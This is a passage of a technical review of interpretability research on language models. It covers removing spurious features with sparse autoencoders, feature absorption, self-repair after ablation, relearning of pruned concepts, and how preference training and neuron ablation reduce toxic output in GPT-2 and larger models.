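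Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose the neurons, which should have been an advantage. Ablating these neurons raised Pythia's profession accuracy to only 75.5% and slightly lowered Gemma's. The researchers explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help to detect the profession. This fits well with the rise in Gemma's gender accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3%, as if the ablation had weakened the evidence about the profession more than the evidence about gender.

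The experiment on Pythia may simply have removed too few neurons. It ablated as many neurons as features, but a behaviour usually involves many more neurons than features. In a separate test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma, the numbers were 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few features destroyed the models' performance on this test, but it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same. A function can therefore look highly redundant when measured in neurons but much less so when measured in features.

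### What retraining adds

Retraining changes only the linear classifier and uses the same biased biographies. In Gemma, it raised profession accuracy from 76.0% to 95.0%, the same accuracy as the classifier trained on balanced data. The ablations had therefore left enough information in the activations to identify the profession, although the old classifier could no longer use it properly.

Removing 43 features probably pushed all the old classifier's scores towards one profession, much as the CLIP edit made ViT-H lean further towards "landbird". The profession and gender accuracies imply an average accuracy of 74.5% for the two groups that break the training pattern, female professors and male nurses. One of them was the worst group, at 50.0%, so the other must have reached 99.0%. A new classifier can correct such a shift by moving its boundary.

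Retraining also tests what the ablations left behind. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so a new classifier could reduce its training error by using any remaining evidence of gender. If strong copies had survived, gender accuracy should have risen back towards its old level. Instead, it fell slightly in Pythia and rose by less than a point in Gemma. This is better evidence of removal than any of the CLIP experiments provided, but it doesn't show that the information was gone. A classifier trained briefly may rely on profession if that has become the easier signal. Training a separate classifier to predict gender from the ablated activations, using balanced biographies, would measure how much was left.

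### Pronouns as the source of the signal

In 2025, a LessWrong post titled *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argued that this task is too simple to show that SHIFT works. Ten of the 55 features that SHIFT removed from Pythia belong to the embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector before the model takes any context into account. Such features can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she" or "his". The post reports what happens when one ablates them separately, without retraining:

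| Pythia features ablated | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 in the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

Removing either set alone achieves most of the gain. This is what one would expect if the gender signal passes through the two sets in sequence. If they carried separate copies in parallel, removing one would leave the other available. Many later features respond to gender only because they receive information from the embedding that the text contains "she", so removing the signal at the embedding also stops them from responding to it. In this respect, spurious features that enter through a few words are easier to remove than the background of a photograph, which enters through many image patches at once.

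The post also reports that SAEs are unnecessary here. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then training a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia, gave 93.7% accuracy on professions and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The comparison depends on the layer, since deletion reached only 86.5% on the later layer that Marks and colleagues used. In another model, deletion worked even with a classifier trained directly on the embeddings.

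A commenter on the post accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but worried that SHIFT might work only because it amounts to word deletion, in which case it should fail wherever deletion fails. The 45 later features give weak evidence against this, since removing them worked fairly well without removing the embedding features. Deletion also requires someone to know about the unwanted feature beforehand. The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It proposes harder tests, such as separating flattery from correctness in the models that score answers during training.

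### Replacing the person and counting the features

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs and added a second dataset, Amazon reviews with a product category and a rating. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the person who judged which features were related to a concept. It often missed related features. After the team adjusted its instructions using 60 features they had labelled themselves, its agreement with them was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judgements about what a feature represents can evidently differ considerably, even for familiar concepts.

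Their score for spurious correlation removal (SCR) is

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

The SHIFT results without retraining score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma by this formula. The Gemma score is low even though its gender accuracy fell to 51.5%, because the shift towards one profession also lowers the score. A low SCR score can therefore mean that much of the unwanted signal remains, or that removing it disturbed the classifier.

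In a second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the tester trains a classifier for each of several related classes. The tester then ablates the features most important for one class and subtracts the drop in the other classifiers' accuracy from the drop in that class's own. If ablating the "nurse" features lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 25 points and the others' by 2, the difference is 23 points. SCR and TPP together test whether a small set of features contains all of a concept and little else.

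In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They chose zero-ablation because it is demanding. Setting features to zero removes a concept's influence completely only if the tester has found every feature that carries it, whereas pushing a few features to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. The SAEBench version of SCR picks features using labels for the unwanted concept, so it tests whether a small removable set exists, not whether a person would recognise it.

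The team removed between 5 and 500 features at a time and focused on sets of 20, small enough for a person to inspect. Removing more features should capture more of the unwanted concept, but it also removes more useful information, so the best number depends on how the SAE divides the concept. In the 2024 work, larger language models needed larger sets before differences between SAEs became clear.

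Larger dictionaries made removal harder. As the number of features in an SAE grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the features became easier to interpret and reproduced the model's activations better, but SCR scores fell for most designs. Ablating 20 features removes 0.5% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.03% of the largest. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the drop by comparing ablation sets of different sizes, and the larger dictionaries still did worse. Someone who switches to a larger dictionary to get clearer labels may therefore find the unwanted concept harder to isolate.

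The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. Its SCR scores generally improved with size in Gemma-2-2B, but it had no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M. These comparisons rest on few datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the existing benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design (*SynthSAEBench*), whereas Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences on SCR in particular.

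### How one concept ends up in many features

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries fail because they break concepts up. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied two ways this happens. They compared SAE features with a linear classifier trained to detect the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct label is known.

*Feature splitting* occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one feature for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Splitting lengthens the list of features to remove, but each one still has a recognisable label.

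*Feature absorption* is more troublesome. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most of them, but not on "short". Feature 1085 was active there instead, and anyone looking at its examples would have labelled it "the word short". To check whether it also represented the initial S, Chanin and colleagues measured how closely each feature aligned with the S direction. Feature 1085 was only about a fifth as well aligned as 6510, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly the same amount in that direction.

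Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's ability to say that "short" begins with S. The effect disappeared when the team removed the S direction from the feature before ablating it. The model had therefore been relying on the S direction, which is not included in the feature's label.

Absorption arises because training rewards an SAE for reproducing the activations and penalises it for the total strength of its active features. Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", a separate feature for each direction gives a total strength of 2, while a single feature pointing midway between them reproduces the same sum at a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by merging the "begins with S" direction into the "short" feature and keeping the general S feature inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues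 proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept always comes with another, and they reproduced it in an artificial dataset with four concepts.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The reported count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. It therefore misses concepts that several features absorb together.

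Suppose an SAE has a feature for the word "alumna", which refers to a woman and also suggests a university. This feature may contain part of the "female" direction, while the general feature for women does not activate on the word. A person running SHIFT could reasonably label the feature "university graduates" and keep it, which would leave some evidence of gender in place. Ablating it would remove that evidence along with some evidence of an academic career. Because the word is rare, the feature would probably have too small an average effect to reach the person's list anyway.

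An editor can try to ease this trade-off by reducing a feature only at some of its values. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that different concepts have overlapping activation ranges in some SAE features, as they do in some neurons. It proposes suppressing a feature strongly at values typical of the unwanted concept alone and weakly at values that other concepts also produce. This would help with the "alumna" feature only if it took different values when gender mattered and when the university did, which seems unlikely for a feature tied to a single word.

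### A larger model and a narrower target

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) extends feature removal to Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family as Gemma-2-2B. It reports that ablating SAE features chosen by their measured effect reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without stopping the model from recognising the demographic associations of names.

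This edit removes one use of gender information and leaves the information available for other tasks, whereas SHIFT tried to make a classifier ignore gender altogether. It doesn't require finding every feature that represents gender, but the features behind the stereotype must be at least partly separate from those behind recognition.

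## Language models in which other parts take over after a removal

SHIFT shortlisted features by their estimated effects in the intact network. Such a list can leave out a backup, which contributes little until another part is removed. Researchers studying the internals of language models have found many backups, along with other changes that follow a removal and hide its effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

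Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", which is the name that appears only once. The team measured success with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the one for the wrong name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

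Three heads in the later layers had the largest direct effects in favour of the right name. The team called them name-mover heads because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers, using averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information and removed the information about which name was right. They expected the model to fail, but the difference between the logits fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little now favoured the right name, and the team called the eight strongest "backup name movers". The negative name movers' effect became weaker, and one of them started to raise the right name's score.

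Before the removal, four of the eight backups already resembled the name movers in what they attended to and copied. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and two attended mostly to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Someone labelling heads in the intact model might therefore have recognised about half of the backups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers and measured how the backups responded. The gap between the two names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already somewhat active before the removal. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other parts seem to have made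 up for the rest.

The list of heads involved was still incomplete after the backups were added. Wang and colleagues tested their list of 26 heads by removing the same heads from the full model and from a version in which only the listed heads worked. If the list included every important head, the two versions should have scored about equally after each removal. A greedy search found removals after which their scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original score of 3.56.

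### Calculating compensation

Compensation is the part of a removed component's effect that later components restore:

compensation = direct effect − total effect.

In this invented example, a model's preference for the right word is a score that sums the contributions of its parts. A late-layer neuron lowers the score in response to the main attention head, and a backup head contributes more when the main head is missing.

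| Part | Intact | Main head ablated | Main and backup heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Opposing neuron | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Score | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The main head's direct effect is 2.0, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6 because the backup head compensates for 0.9 and the opposing neuron for 0.5. Ablating only the backup head would lower the score by 0.2, so adding the two heads' separate effects would give a combined importance of 0.8. Ablating both together lowers the score by 1.7, about twice as much. Gong and colleagues found almost the same ratio in GPT-2 small, where removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

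In the table, the backup head continues the main head's work, so an unwanted ability may survive the removal. The opposing neuron only stops cancelling part of what the main head wrote. If it were the only part to react, no other part would have taken over, and the small total effect of the removal would be a fair measure of the main head's contribution after the cancellation.

### The Hydra effect

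Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

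The team used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They removed whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. Before and after each removal, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer. Removing most layers lowered that answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect a drop at least that large if the layer feeds later layers as well as the output.

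In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The team named this response after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. This smaller reduction accounted for a growing share of the compensation further into the network.

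In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was also quite regular there. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Early layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect, but removing them did a lot of damage. Like a small total effect, a small direct effect therefore doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant.

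### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and tested on general text, a broader sample than factual prompts. They studied models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest.

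For many heads in later layers, other parts compensated for the head's removal, but usually incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. In other cases the damage exceeded the direct effect, because later parts needed the head's output. One head in Pythia-410M often had a considerable direct effect, but this effect did not predict how much removing the head would change the output.

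Heads in the last layer showed compensation too, although no attention or MLP layer remained to react. The cause was normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running sum by a scale S that grows with the size of the sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If D is the head's direct effect and its replacement adds nothing, the change in the right word's logit is

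change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × D.

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling by 2% restores more than half of the loss. In many layers, rescaling made up for an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

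Rescaling, however, raises all the scores in proportion, so it has much less effect on the choice between two words. If the right word leads its rival by 2, a 2% change of scale adds only 0.04 to the lead. This is consistent with the evidence from GPT-2's name task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

Single neurons in the last MLP layer also helped compensate for removed heads. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct word's score and lowered it less after the removal. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect, but it was not always the same neuron. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so removing a fixed list of such neurons would not prevent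 compensation on other text.

### Opposition in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Work from 2026 suggests that much of it may come from opposition between parts that already exists before any part is removed.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running sum, without removing anything. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing the first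 contribution should therefore also remove much of the correction. This can't explain every case of compensation, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still compensates.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, examined individual neurons and similar small units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged short statements true or false. They selected units whose output weights strongly favoured or suppressed words such as "true", "false" or "lie". In each model, only one or two of these units, which they call the core, reliably contributed to the right answer. Replacing the core's value with its value on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Many other units favoured or suppressed such words just as clearly but had no effect or pushed against the right answer, so the output weights did not show whether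 a unit helped.

Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between a true and a false statement, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. Between +1 and −1, a unit's support for the right answer was close to a straight line:

support = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the support that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, which the team calls counterweights, γ was negative, so support rose steadily as the core's signal weakened. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight went from lowering the preference for the right answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the team weakened and then reversed the core's signal. A backup that switched on only at some level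 of damage would have produced a bend instead of a line.

The same scale shows why different ablations can give different results. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Replacing both values with 4 removes the difference. Setting them to 0 moves the neuron beyond its value for "false", which reverses the signal on the true statement (λ = −2) and doubles it on the false one (λ = +2). Someone who assumed that zero-ablation only removed the neuron would misinterpret how all the units that depend on it respond.

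Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair does have a single explanation, the release of opposition that was already there. Of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven had negative slopes here too. Uncontrolled doses might also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. But the main evidence comes from a single kind of question with a one-word answer, and nobody has yet tested the rule on ordinary text. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the reactions the team checked, but this doesn't contradict the earlier 30%. Replacing a value with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum, and the team measured the gap between two answers, which rescaling hardly affects.

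A gradual response can be as troublesome as a sudden one for someone editing the model, because a part with a negative slope supports the old answer more after the removal, whether or not it was already active.

### Choosing what to remove when backups exist

The three name mover heads had the largest direct effects on the task, yet removing all of them changed the result by only 5%. Someone editing the model who relied on that figure would have dismissed the most important heads. They would also have missed the backup heads, which take over after the removal, if they had tested those heads in the intact model.

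Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every test of a single part in the intact model. Suppose a backup head outputs 1 minus the main head's output, and the main head always outputs 1. The backup then outputs zero on every input, just as a head with no function would. It has no active examples to label it from, and ablating it changes nothing.

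Mueller suggested testing the other components again after a removal. Gong and colleagues refined this by subtracting each head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the name movers are removed. This ranks heads that have become more important above those that always matter. They tested the ranking on the eight known backups by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

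| Ranking | Probability that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best of the other scores from the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.76 |
| Increase between the two | 0.94 |

The method depends on first finding the right main heads, so an editor who misses the main components will also miss their backups. When Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40.

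Even with the right starting point, the ranking doesn't produce an exact list of backup heads. The team removed the name movers along with the eight highest-ranked heads and measured the gap between the two names. This gap differed by 0.99 from the gap after removing the documented backups, only a little less than the difference of 1.24 for eight random heads. In twelve further tests on four mechanisms, the ranking correlated only weakly with how much each head compensated (0.12 on average).

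Labels may sometimes do better than these intact-model tests. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, even with nothing removed. A label based on varied text could reveal this ability when a test on one task does not. Such a label would help less with a unit that only opposes others, since the model's own intermediate results may activate that unit, rather than any recognisable property of the text.

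### How serious the problem is

Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation may not prevent an editor from finding the main ones. If compensation hides 70% of an effect of 1.0, the remaining 0.3 still stands out when most components have effects near 0.01. But compensation can change which borderline components the editor counts as important. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, don't seem to have backups.

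They also warn that some apparent repair may happen only because ablation puts the model in unusual states, as seems to be the case with the rescaling. In Pythia-160M, zero-ablating one helpful head in the last layer could raise the right word's score through normalisation alone. They recommend either avoiding zero-ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

This is a good reason for caution when using an ablation to explain how the intact model works. It is less reassuring about editing, because the edited model will run without the component, and any reaction to its absence, accidental or not, becomes part of the model's behaviour.

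Some of the reaction also looks less accidental. The backup name movers are mostly in the same layers as the name movers or in later ones. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the running sum that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy the name. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually act on it first and cancel it. Rushing and Nanda call this view the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers can each improve the current guess, so if one is removed, another can make the improvement instead. They present it as speculative, partly because some tasks seem to need specialised heads in a fixed order.

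### Concepts that return with further training

The reactions described so far happen immediately and without any change to the weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied a slower kind of recovery. They trained three small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and trained the models again.

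The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of names the model marks that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
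| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to mark names after the removal, but regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. DistilGPT2 lost little of this ability when the team removed its place neurons, and much more when they removed the same number of neurons at random. The neurons that responded most distinctively to places were evidently not the ones DistilGPT2 most needed to mark names.

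The speed of DistilBERT's recovery is hard to interpret. Recovery took two epochs of training on labelled place names, which is not much quicker than the three epochs the model originally needed to learn the task. As in the retraining of VGG-19, there is no comparison with a model that had never learned the task.

The new place neurons were in different layers from the old ones. In DistilBERT, which has six layers, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to places fell from 22% to 9%, and the fourth layer's rose from 14% to 20%. These figures come from a ranking, so they show where the response was concentrated but not how strong it was. In GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across its layers. The paper also reports a shift to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but it gives the last layer's share before pruning as 26% in one place and 7% in another.

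Lo and colleagues found that neurons which took up the concept after pruning had often responded to related words before, though they caution that the link is not clear-cut. In the original DistilBERT, the words that most activated neuron 4148 were "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining they were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" had returned, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Someone labelling the neurons before pruning would have had little reason to list this one as a place neuron.

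## Pruning neurons linked to toxic text or to a skill

Some neurons are easier to label than the DistilBERT neuron that began responding to place names after pruning, because we can calculate which words they make more likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found neurons in GPT-2 medium that make insults and swear words more likely. They studied what happened to these neurons when further training made the model less toxic. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, with 4,096 neurons in each layer's MLP.

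### From a probe to a list of toxic neurons

Each MLP neuron has a key vector k, which determines when the neuron responds, and a value vector v, which it adds to the running sum x. The whole MLP adds

Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x),

where m is the neuron's activation and σ is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.

The team first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe used the model's last layer, averaged over each comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors, so the team ranked all the value vectors by how closely they aligned with that direction and kept the top 128.

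They then checked which words these vectors promote. GPT-2 scores each word by the dot product of the word's vector e with the final running sum. A neuron with activation m and vector v therefore directly multiplies the word's probability, before rescaling, by exp(m e·v). If e·v is 0.5 and m is 2, the factor is about 2.7. For neuron 770 in layer 19, the words with the highest e·v were mostly obscenities, along with "garbage" and "trash". For neuron 771 in layer 12, they included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

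To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6. These results show that the directions promote toxic text, but not how much the neurons contribute, because the subtraction is the same size whether or not the neuron is active and also offsets what other components add in that direction.

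### What preference training changed

The further training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

−log S(β log P − β log N),

where P is the preferred continuation's probability divided by its probability under the original model, N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation, S is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The team made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia prompts, with a toxic continuation as the rejected one. DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

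DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to many tiny changes in earlier layers that together shift the running sum away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. When they multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

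### Ablating the toxic neurons directly

If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, switching them off should have a similar effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same model and prompts in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*. They ranked neurons by how similar their value vectors were to the probe, then set the activations of the top ones to zero.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
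|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Top 100 neurons ablated | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| Top 1,000 neurons ablated | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Top 200 with positive activations ablated | 0.366 | 21.8 |
| Top 1,000 with positive activations ablated | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| Top 2,000 with positive activations ablated | 0.319 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Ablating the top 200 neurons with positive activations achieved about a third of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with almost no increase in perplexity. Ablating 2,000 achieved just over half of DPO's reduction but raised perplexity by about a third.

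Ablating 1,000 neurons regardless of the sign of their activations reduced toxicity less than ablating 100. The activation function allows small negative values, and a neuron with a toxic value vector and a negative activation pushes the running sum away from toxicity, so ablating it removes that effect. This is common, because about 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons have negative average activations. A list of the words a neuron promotes describes only its value vector, so an editor who relies on the list can easily remove neurons that were reducing toxicity.

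Yang and colleagues calculated how DPO changed each neuron's contribution along the probe's direction, then divided the neurons that became less toxic into four groups. The table gives each group's share of the reduction. It also gives the original model's toxicity score when the team set only that group's activations to their average values after DPO.

| Value vector | Activation | Effect of DPO | Share of the reduction | Toxicity if only this group changes |
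|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Less positive | 31.8% | 0.335 |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Less negative | 37.3% | 0.410 |
| Toxic | Negative | More negative | 30.9% with the group below | 0.413 |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | More positive | 30.9% with the group above | 0.455 |

The largest share came from neurons whose value vectors look harmless or even helpful because they point away from toxicity. When the activation of such a neuron is negative, its effect reverses and it promotes toxicity.

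Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity by 0.339 to 0.114, below DPO's score. The separate effects add up to 0.199. The last group had no effect alone, but adding it to the other three lowered toxicity from 0.193 to 0.114. As with the pairs of units in the digit classifier, a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not establish redundancy.

The percentages are shares of the gross reduction in toxicity. More than two fifths of the neurons became more toxic during DPO. On the probe's scale, the four groups reduced toxicity by 48.0, but the other neurons offset most of that, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The first group's 31.8% share is about 15.3, more than twice the net reduction.

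In a 2025 revision, retitled *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, the toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect on the toxicity score across GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the earlier experiment, changing the whole first group reproduced about 48% of the effect. The revision's figures are probably lower because it counts only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, whereas the first group includes any neuron whose value vector leans towards the probe's direction. Someone who selects neurons by the words they visibly promote would find the smaller set.

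The revision also tests an edit that needs only the probe. It takes the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe's direction and changes each one's activation by 1% towards less toxicity.

| Model | Original toxicity | DPO | Four groups set to their values after DPO | 1% change to 55% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
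| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The edit matched or beat DPO in all four models and hardly changed perplexity, but it somewhat reduced the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones. In Llama this overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO. In every model, a 5% change to half the neurons reduced toxicity less than a 1% change to 55% of them. This is puzzling, because one would expect the opposite if many small effects simply added up.

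These experiments contradict the idea that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons, but not the finding that it leaves the ability to produce toxic text in place. Yang and colleagues object that multiplying key vectors by ten is unrealistic, and that restoring toxicity this way doesn't show how DPO reduced it. But in their own test, doubling the seven key vectors raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.487. A few toxic neurons can therefore restore the behaviour even though removing them doesn't stop it.

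All these calculations also treat toxicity as a single direction. The team split the 128 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium into three main directions, which corresponded roughly to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of all value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so removing a neuron to reduce one kind of toxicity could increase another.

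### Cutting twelve connections

An editor can avoid labels by searching for cuts that change the model's behaviour. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) did this with GPT-2 small in *Circuit Breaking*. They treated the model as a network of 158 parts (its attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and output) with 11,611 connections between them. Cutting a connection from one head to another stops only the second head from receiving the first head's normal output.

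Each connection gets a weight w between 0 and 1. The receiving part gets w times the sender's real output plus 1 − w times its ablated value. All weights start at 1, and training then minimises

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ Σ(1 − w).

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so this rewards cuts that make toxic text harder to predict without making ordinary text harder to predict. The last term penalises the number of cuts. (The formula printed for GPT-2 sums w instead of 1 − w, which would reward cutting, contrary to the stated aim.) At the end, rounding each weight determines whether its connection is kept or cut. The ordinary text came from web pages, and the toxic text came from posts on a 4chan forum.

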